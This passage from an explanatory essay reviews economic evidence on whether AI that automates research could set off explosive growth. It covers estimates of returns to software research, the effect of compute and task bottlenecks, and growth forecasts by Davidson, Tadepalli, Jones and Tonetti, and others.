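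The timing also fits imperfectly, because world population growth kept rising until 1968, long after growth in the leading economies had levelled off. This mismatch matters less if most research took place in rich countries, where birth rates fell earlier.

### How much of the curve is real

The early data rest partly on assumptions. Roodman calculates total income by multiplying population by income per person. For 10,000 BC, he sets income per person at $400 a year, a subsistence level. Before 1500, he has worldwide income estimates only for the years 1 and 1000, and he fills the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person in his series falls after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe. The population figures are also uncertain, by around 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

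Roodman checked whether such errors matter. Raising or lowering all the figures in line with their uncertainty moves the median date of infinite output only to 2043 or 2050. Using an older output series by DeLong (1998) also gives the same overall pattern. These checks make a general acceleration hard to dismiss, but they can't show whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps.

The main dispute is whether growth accelerated through continuous feedback or through a structural change around the Industrial Revolution. According to Davidson, most papers on very long-run growth emphasise the structural change. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Davidson's report, suggests that growth may have risen in one slow step between 1500 and 1900. In that case there was no continuous feedback for a new kind of researcher to restart, although another step would remain possible. Roodman's high readings for 1820 to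 1913 favour this view. Kremer's evidence is mixed, because he finds no break in 1800 in his full sample but finds one if the data stop in 1960. Evidence for continuous feedback comes from India and China, where population growth was already rising with population by 1600 and 1750 respectively, before industry had much effect on either.

A newer test also finds a break. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted, apparently in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refitted the curve to data up to 2023. He finds roughly exponential growth until 3000 BC, a weak acceleration until about 1700, and then a much steeper hyperbola until 2000, when growth began to fall below it. If the pattern before 1700 had continued, the world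 would now have about 0.8 billion people.

Even Yakovenko's early curve accelerates, and would reach infinity in the year 3130. His results suggest that a feedback existed before industry but was too weak to produce the modern world by itself. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. However, his early figures come from a database that Roodman avoided because it fills gaps by interpolation, which could make early growth look more regular than it was. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) also fits different curves to different periods, including one for 1970 to 2023.

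Even a perfectly hyperbolic population curve would not prove that more people caused growth by having more ideas. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reproduces the curve with a model of how innovations combine. Davidson reports Garfinkel's argument that new ideas were not the main driver of growth before the industrial era. Kremer himself mentions settling new land and biological evolution as possible causes of very early growth. The isolated regions are better evidence for the role of ideas, because they differed in technology as well as population.

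### From people to AI

Population history makes it plausible that researchers can outpace moderately diminishing returns when their number can grow with output. It is weak evidence that they can do so at the β of about 3 estimated for the American economy, because that inference depends on how much land mattered and how much of the historical acceleration came from the feedback between population and ideas.

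Davidson expects AI to restore the loop. It could run much faster with AI, since world population growth never exceeded 2.1% a year. AI researchers also get cheaper as technology improves, while the amount of food a person needs stays roughly the same. And although people wanted fewer children as they got richer, they have no obvious reason to want fewer AI systems.

The old loop was stronger in other respects. People both farmed and invented, so population growth added workers and researchers together. The closest AI equivalent is automating both production and research. Before 1880, extra output also led to more people largely without planning, whereas companies and governments would have to keep choosing to spend extra output on computers. Population history is a poor guide to AI that automates only its own development, for which the returns to software research matter much more.

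## Measuring returns in AI software research

Whether AI can set off an explosion by improving its own software on a fixed number of computers depends on whether r is above 1 in software research. Researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software since 2024. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2, and most of the ranges around them include 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

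On a balanced growth path, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Applying this to software requires measures of both technology and research effort. The usual measure of technology is efficiency, the inverse of the computing power a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

In computer vision tasks such as recognising images, the computing power needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the people who published on computer vision and deep learning, and their figures imply that this number doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.45 times each time the number of researchers doubled.

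This simple ratio is reliable only on a balanced path, and an average growth rate isn't enough to tell whether a field is on one. Erdil and colleagues therefore also used a Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of possible values for λ and β and narrows it with the data. Their 90% range for r was 0.03 to 37 before they used any data. The table shows the results for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two older kinds of software.

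| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r, simple ratio | r, Bayesian median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

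Only the range for logic solvers excludes a value of one. The ranges are also narrower than the data alone would justify. Each field contributes a single trend, and Erdil and colleagues chose their starting assumptions so that efficiency and research effort would typically both grow exponentially.

The separate exponents look wrong too. The median λ is above one in all four fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the pace should less than double. The ratio of λ to β may still be about right, because errors in the two can cancel, but this is unconfirmed.

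### Chess, where the data are better

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has much better data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted these into efficiency by treating about 99 rating points as equivalent to a doubling of computing power. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on the project's shared testing platform.

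With this much data, they could estimate both exponents, λ (0.39) and β (0.48). That makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple ratio of growth rates would have been 2.4, because efficiency grew 55% a year and testing only 23%.

The two estimates differ because Stockfish was not on a balanced path. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish was improving almost three times as fast, so its progress should have been slowing. This temporary speed makes the simple ratio overstate returns. The same error could affect any young field where only an average growth rate is available, including language models.

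Efficiency also jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The statistical model allows for jumps, but a series with only one large jump is little help in estimating how often they occur. If progress in AI depends on a few such innovations, an average over ten years may be a poor guide to the next ten.

The chess data give some evidence that research effort affects progress. If testing had no effect, there would have been about a 0.4% chance of a fit this good. When Erdil and colleagues ran the same test on the American productivity data from Bloom and colleagues, the chance was 13%. Productivity and research effort rose together so closely that 66 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. An r of about 0.3 for the American economy therefore depends on assuming that researchers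 contributed to growth, a reasonable assumption that these data barely support.

Even for chess, the cause could run the other way, since people may do more testing when a program is improving quickly.

### Estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the Bayesian method to language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. As Tadepalli reports, their central estimate is 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Their estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09.

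The number of published papers is a poor measure of the research behind a language model. Residual connections, a standard part of these models, came largely from work on computer vision, which a count of papers on language would leave out. Including every computer vision paper would overstate the research, since most have nothing to do with language. Companies also do a great deal of research that they never publish.

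Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared growth in efficiency with growth in research effort across several fields in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), and Tadepalli gives their range as 1 to 4. Li and colleagues use a newer central estimate of 1.39 in their illustrations, taken from a 2026 paper by Chan and others. That estimate combines a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01, so it also implausibly implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress.

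Ord defines r differently, as 1 + λ − β, so estimates of r are comparable only when they use the same definition. The threshold is one under either definition, but the chess estimate, for example, would be 0.92 under Ord's instead of 0.83.

### From 1.4 up to 4 and down to 1.2

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start with the estimate for computer vision and adjust it for ways a future explosion would differ from the past.

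| Adjustment | Effect | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training, for example through better prompting | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains on ever larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
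| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Some steps have evidence behind them. The factor of 2 lies between about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long image recognition took to double in efficiency, nine months in one and 16 months in the other, which held the level of performance fixed. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that other steps are closer to guesses.

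The final value is close to the starting one only because large adjustments nearly cancel. The upward adjustments alone would give 4, and the downward ones alone would give about 0.4. Davidson and Houlden's own range is almost the same, from 0.4 to 3.6. They set it by dividing and multiplying 1.2 by three, and they treat equal percentage steps within it as equally likely. Their probability of about 60% that software progress would accelerate follows from these two choices.

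They also assume that r falls as software approaches its maximum efficiency. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero while software improves ten-billion-fold, r drops below one after only about a 50-fold improvement. An r that starts slightly above one would then produce a short acceleration instead of a singularity.

### People or computers?

All these estimates divide by the growth of research effort, but AI companies have been adding computers even faster than they've been hiring people. The value of r depends heavily on how much of the progress came from each.

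Ho and Whitfill use figures for OpenAI since late 2022. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1 billion on computing for research and $700 million on salaries. After adjusting for other costs, Ho and Whitfill give computing a weight of about two thirds in research.

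The same figures yield three values of r:

| What counts as research effort | Growth rate of effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Staff and computing | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Staff and computing, with computing fixed once AI takes over | depends on AI labour | 0.32 |

If the weights are right, the last value is the relevant one for an explosion on a fixed number of computers. When labour has a weight of one third, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%, so Ho and Whitfill divide r by three. This lowers even their estimate of 1.89 for language models to 0.63.

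Davidson and Houlden reduce r for the same reason, but only by a quarter. They argue that the most important experiments are almost as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies still cannot run more of them than before because training runs have grown too. If so, extra computing power contributed less to past progress than the spending suggests.

But elsewhere their model gives computing a weight of one half. With that weight and OpenAI's growth rates, the reduction would be about 60%, and the final r in their table would be about 0.6 instead of 1.2. The disagreement about whether r exceeds one therefore comes largely from this step, which depends on how well AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power.

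The estimate of r also depends on which people are counted. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Research and engineering staff in the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that would raise his estimate from about 1.1 to about 4. Leading companies use ideas from outside, which favours the wider count, but they may be the only ones with enough computers to test whether those ideas work at full scale.

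### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Measures of efficiency have a similar problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that some apparent progress in software may have been possible only because computing power was growing. In that case r would be lower once computing power stopped growing.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining older language models with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli's summary, the innovations they could account for raised efficiency about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023 at the scale of the largest models. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 for the rest.

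Tadepalli compares four measures of efficiency. Dividing each by the growth of staff at leading companies gives these values of r:

| Measure of efficiency | Improvement a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Running a language model that reaches a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed level of performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance, 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
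| Training a language model, counting only gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

An r of 0.10 is probably too low for a company that already has many computers, since innovations that work only at large scale would still work there. But nobody knows how many such innovations remain to be found once that scale stops growing.

Tadepalli gives the first measure half the weight and divides the rest equally among the other three, which produces an r of 1.07. Without the scale-independent measure, r would be 1.26.

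He prefers the first measure because the cost of running a model determines how many AI researchers a company can have. Most earlier estimates use the cost of training, and the returns may differ between the two. The measure of running costs is also limited, because it covers less than two years and infers efficiency from the prices of models that anyone can download.

### Doing tasks more cheaply and doing new ones

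If a model becomes ten times cheaper to run, the same budget buys ten times as much of the work it could already do, but it still can't do the rest. The equation with a single r implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

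He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work that AI gets out of a computer on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. As technology A improves, efficiency rises in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). The numbers of people and computers stay fixed. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution ε below one. An explosion then requires two conditions:

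λη/β > 1

λμ/((1 − ε)β) > 1

Earlier estimates of r are attempts to measure the left side of the first condition, the returns to research in efficiency. The second condition concerns capability. If AI labour were unlimited, the remaining human tasks would still cap research effort at L · (human-only share)^(−1/(1−ε)), where L is the number of human researchers. With Tadepalli's ε of 0.61, halving the human-only share raises this cap about sixfold. The second condition requires the cap to more than double whenever cumulative research doubles.

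If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, AI needs very little compute for the tasks it can do, but the tasks people still do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves fast enough, AI takes over more and more tasks, but the same computers have to do all of them, and the amount of AI labour grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of research. The slower of the two processes determines the long-run outcome, however fast the other is.

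Earlier work makes parts of this distinction. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026) model research as picking apples, where AI can reach apples only up to a certain height. Tadepalli notes that they treat AI labour as abundant, so their model covers capability but not efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the two but does not derive its elasticities from a model of individual tasks.

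### How fast AI takes on new tasks

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the growth in AI capability from the length of the tasks that AI can do. To forecast AI capabilities, METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured in hours of skilled human work. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

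Tadepalli then needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. He estimates from the human completion times of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that previously only people could do. He attributes 46% of the growth in the horizon to software and the rest to computing power.

| Returns to research in | Main estimate | Median in simulations | 95% range | Simulations above one |
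|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Whichever is lower | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning everything else would.

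The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks because the figure of 60% comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour would lower that figure to 30% and the main estimate of capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike much real research. Tadepalli further assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.

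His numbers imply that, with both software and computing power improving, the share of research work that only people can do should currently shrink by about 92% a year. Companies could check this. If the share is shrinking much more slowly, capability could be the obstacle after all.

The model also leaves out experiments. Its computers only run AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for testing ideas cannot slow progress in the model. If AI became better than the best people at choosing what to study, this would enter the model only as greater efficiency, which may understate its effect.

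### What AI companies report

AI companies have better data on their own research than any outsider. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work, but that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues, who describe that report, note that OpenAI's computing power was also growing and that people still had to steer the work.

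Converting these figures into research effort requires knowing how much work an agent does in a day compared with a human. If the two did equal work, and agents could do any task, OpenAI's research effort would have roughly quadrupled. If an agent did a tenth as much, effort would have risen by about 31%.

Even an exact measurement of the speed-up is not enough to estimate r. Suppose AI doubles a company's research effort and λ is one. The rate of software progress doubles immediately, whether r is 0.5 or 2. If AI does all the research, progress later slows down if r is 0.5 and speeds up if r is 2.

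To estimate r, a company would have to track its total research effort, including work done by AI, alongside software efficiency at a fixed level of performance. If efficiency kept tripling every year while effort quadrupled, r would be about 0.8 once progress had time to adjust. The company would also have to separate out the contribution of new computers.

Anthropic has collected some of the data needed to measure capability. According to Tadepalli, it sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. It published only totals. Repeating the ratings with the same list of tasks would directly measure how fast the human-only share is shrinking.

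Past data cannot show what happens when research effort grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. The equation behind all these estimates was built for economies that grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill, like Trammell, doubt that adding researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software, or testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford the largest of these tests.

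## Inputs that cannot be automated or built quickly

The conditions for an explosion assume that a task keeps its share of spending however cheap AI makes it, which is true only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, is one. If ε is below one, spending shifts towards the tasks that stay expensive, and those tasks increasingly limit growth. Dalgaard and Kreiner's example also used an elasticity of substitution, but between knowledge and researchers rather than between tasks.

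### One task becomes a thousand times cheaper

Imagine an economy in which people do two tasks, writing reports and nursing patients, and half of all spending goes to each. The labour needed for one unit of output is

cost = [½ · c₁^(1−ε) + ½ · c₂^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of labour that each task takes, both equal to one at first. Software then cuts the labour needed for reports to a thousandth. At ε = 0.5, the cost falls to (½ · √0.001 + ½)², or about 0.27. Once most of the report writers have moved into nursing, the same workforce produces 3.8 times as much as before.

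| ε | Output when reports are 1,000 times cheaper (start = 1) | Output when they are a million times cheaper | Share of spending on reports at 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 500,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.76 | 3.99 | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.66 | 2.69 | 0.8% |

Every further improvement in report writing raises output when ε = 1, but when ε = 0.5, output can never exceed four times its original level, because people must still nurse the patients even if reports are free. If people do a share h of equally important tasks and machines do the rest at no cost, the maximum output is h^(−1/(1−ε)) times what people would produce without machines.

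Tadepalli's cap on research effort has the same form. Suppose AI permanently takes over 95% of research tasks and people keep the other 5%. At ε = 0.5, research effort can rise to 400 times what the same people could achieve alone. With r at 0.32, technology ends up 6.8 times as high as it would otherwise be, equivalent to almost 150 years of progress at 1.3% a year. But once effort nears the ceiling, it grows only as fast as the number of human researchers. Growth is then semi-endogenous again, at Jones's rate of λn/β.

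### What is essential and hard to improve

William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth tend to become a smaller part of the economy. Farming, for example, became so productive that it now accounts for little of a rich country's spending. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to AI and conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

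They use it to explain why two centuries of automation haven't already made growth explode. In the simplest model of automation, where ε is one, each newly automated task raises both the growth rate and machine owners' share of income. Neither rose steadily over most of the twentieth century. With ε below one, automation still raises the owners' share, but falling machine prices reduce it. If the two effects balance, growth can be steady and the owners' share can stay well below 100%, even when machines do almost all the tasks.

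Aghion, Jones and Jones extend the argument to research and find that essential human tasks can prevent an explosion. They add that growth could slow or even end if some steps in innovation need people, because AI might make it easier for firms to take business from one another, which would discourage people from doing those steps.

### Weak links in the American economy

Jones calls tasks like these weak links. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026), he points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) asks whether someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing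 would become would have predicted that American growth would stay at about 2%.

Jones thinks AI could well speed up growth, but he expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He also has a professional connection to an AI company, having co-authored a September 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much weak links have mattered. In their model, a person or a machine can do any task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. They set ε at 0.3, mainly because estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model ε must be lower than that. They also note that the share of American business income going to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If ε were above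 one, that share should have risen.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a value of 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* but acknowledge that estimates range from below one to above one.

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how far each was automated in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2%.

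A firm replaces a worker when a machine costs the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task much faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti put the difference at 3.6 percentage points a year or more. If firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for any new task, private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. The machines would have become extremely good at the third of tasks they already did, but those tasks would have shrunk to almost nothing as a share of spending.

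These results depend on ChatGPT's judgements, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation is half as high, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The choice of ε matters less, as the lost growth is still 57% when ε is 0.1.

### Free software and free thinking

The same model gives an estimate of what AI could add if it did a fixed set of tasks perfectly and for nothing. If those tasks account for a share s of spending and all other work stays as it is, output rises by a factor of

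(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% at ε = 0.5 and by less than 1% at ε = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. If that work became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 18% at ε = 0.3 and by 50% at ε = 0.5, and it would more than triple at ε = 0.75.

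The low figures assume that the replaced workers produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, human output in those jobs would double. With the same number of machines, the gain at ε = 0.3 would then be about 48% instead of 18%, but it would still be a one-off gain.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then model how automation leads to more automation. Research uses part of the economy's output, so automating production also automates research, and new ideas make machines good enough to take over more tasks. They set λ at 1 and φ at −2, close to the estimates for the American economy, and let the population grow by 1% a year. In one simulation, machines improve at the pace of private business since 1950, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.

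| | Pace of private business | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| If people always keep 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls to a low rate | growth eventually falls to a low rate |
| If machines eventually do everything | explosion, but no visible difference for 75 years | infinite income before 2060 |

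At the pace of private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had never sped up. These numbers are preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites a version in which the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier.

A third case falls between the two long-run cases in the table: the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The outcome then depends on how much output eventually rises after a lasting 1% increase in research spending. If it rises by more than 1%, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95% at the pace of private business and 2.06% at the pace of computers. They describe a rise of exactly 1% as a knife-edge condition.

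At 0.95%, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, and at 0.9% it would reach 9%. Data on past automation are far too rough to tell these values apart, so this model can't be used to predict long-run growth. Its prediction of slow acceleration over the next few decades is more robust, as long as machines do not start taking over tasks much faster than before.

### How fast automation would have to spread

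When ε is below one, adding more AI workers raises output by less and less, which Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening". They argue that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this effect, though an economy only slightly above the threshold might take decades to show an explosion.

How fast is fast enough can be worked out from the ceiling on research effort. At ε = 0.5, halving the human share of tasks raises the ceiling fourfold. For research with a fixed number of people, technology can keep growing at its current rate g only if the human share shrinks each year by at least

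(1 − ε) · g / r

Here g/r is the growth in research effort needed to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. This restates Tadepalli's condition on capability as a speed. The required speed rises with growth, so an explosion needs AI to take over the remaining tasks at an ever faster rate.

The simulations by Jones and Tonetti give a corresponding speed for the whole economy. When output and research spending grow by 3% a year, people get better at their own tasks by about 0.5% a year, and automation has to supply the rest:

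0.5% + x/(1 − 0.3) > 3%

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The inequality holds when x is above 1.75%. To sustain 10% growth, x would have to be 5.8%, and to sustain 30% growth it would have to be 17.5%.

The historical rate for private business, 1.7%, is almost exactly the threshold for 3% growth, so a small error in ChatGPT's judgements would be enough to change which side of it the economy falls on. The 4.2% measured in the computer industry could sustain growth of about 7%. None of the industries that Jones and Tonetti studied came close to 17.5%, although the data mostly predate recent AI systems.

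AI research may be changing much faster. With Tadepalli's central values, the human share of AI research has to shrink by about 29% a year. His estimate from the lengths of tasks that AI can complete implies that better software alone is shrinking it by about 69% a year. Including shorter tasks when estimating how much work AI takes over would lower that figure to about 37%, still above the required 29%. This is the best evidence, though indirect, that automation can outpace bottlenecks in at least one field.

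Rapid automation now might not last. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which AI learns each task from data the economy produces by doing that task. If the number of machines is fixed, the human share of tasks falls only as a power of time, so its percentage decline slows each year. For example, a share proportional to 1/t shrinks by about 10% in the tenth year and 1% in the hundredth.

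But if the economy can also build more machines, Farboodi and colleagues prove that growth becomes infinite at a finite date, even when tasks are strong complements and extra data quickly become less useful. More machines produce more output, which produces more data, and the data let machines take over further tasks. The proof relies on data eventually making machines good enough for any task. If some jobs must always go to people, because customers or the law require it, output again has a ceiling.

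### Whether experiments limit AI researchers

Even if AI did every research task, it would still need computers to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish computing for experiments from computing for running AI researchers and computing for training new models. A company could run short of any of these, or of training data. Experiments matter most in the debate about a software explosion, because if the number of computers were fixed, there would be many more AI researchers but no more computers for their experiments.

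Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace research effort in the idea production function with a combination of researchers and computing power. Here ε measures how easily one replaces the other. Extra researchers could make up for scarce computing by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. With AI doing the work of all researchers and the number of computers fixed, growth in software explodes under these conditions:

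| ε between researchers and computing | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| exactly 1 | φ + (labour's weight) · λ > 1 |
| below 1 | φ > 1 |

Most estimates of software returns were meant to test the condition in the top row, r > 1. In the bottom row, the available computers cap research effort, so an explosion requires a φ even higher than Romer's. Whitfill and Wu note that with such a φ, software would also explode with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

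They estimated ε from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, giving 27 yearly observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond by using far more computing per employee, computing and labor are probably good substitutes.

On this measure ε is 2.58, which means that research computing per employee rose about sixfold each time the price of computing halved relative to wages. Companies therefore spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing as it got cheaper, which happens only when ε is above one.

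Whitfill and Wu then measured the same input by the number of experiments a company could run at almost the scale of the biggest training runs, instead of by raw computing power. This is in line with Davidson and Houlden's argument that the most important experiments are that large. More efficient software doesn't raise this number, because it improves the experiments and the largest training runs equally. The estimate of ε dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

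The two estimates conflict because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Frontier models grew so quickly that one experiment at their scale became more expensive even relative to researchers' wages. Both estimates use the same company spending, a growing share of which went to computing. When the input is defined as computing, its share rose as it got cheaper, so it looks like a substitute for researchers. Defining the input as large experiments makes it look like a complement instead, because the same share rose as the experiments got more expensive.

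Whitfill and Wu leave open which measure is right. The data are better for raw computing, but if that measure were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. This second point is weaker than it seems, because they had no separate figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, which makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. The estimate near zero therefore shows little more than that staff numbers didn't respond to relative prices once training is accounted for.

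The high estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of computing prices. The second figure is below the threshold and would rule out an explosion on a fixed number of computers, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

In practice, how far ε is below one matters a great deal. The table shows how much unlimited AI researchers could speed up research if the number of computers were fixed and λ = 1. Ho and Whitfill give computing a weight of about two thirds, and Davidson and Houlden give it one half.

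| ε | Largest speed-up if computing has a weight of two thirds | If it has a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

At ε = 0.9, software progress can't reach infinity, but a company might do a year's research in ten days. At 0.5, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would at most double the pace of research. This limit would also rise if AI got steadily better at predicting how a large model will behave from tests on small ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for such predictions but hold their accuracy constant.

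### Forecasts for the next 15 years

It is possible to expect AI to become far more capable without expecting economic growth to explode soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline.

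They recommend first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate that implies. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the American average. Quadrupling it takes about 10% a year, and a tenfold increase takes 16.6%.

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion and say that even a textbook model with innocuous-looking numbers can produce one. They argue that double-digit growth would require five things to happen together:

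- AI would have to take over work quickly throughout the economy.
- People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI produces.
- Firms would have to invest in producing it and find buyers for it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks would have to cause no great economic damage.
- Automated research would have to make technology improve explosively.

The condition on spending restates the assumption about ε in everyday terms. If AI makes legal advice almost free and people spend the savings on restaurant meals and care from other people, spending moves to work that AI hasn't sped up.

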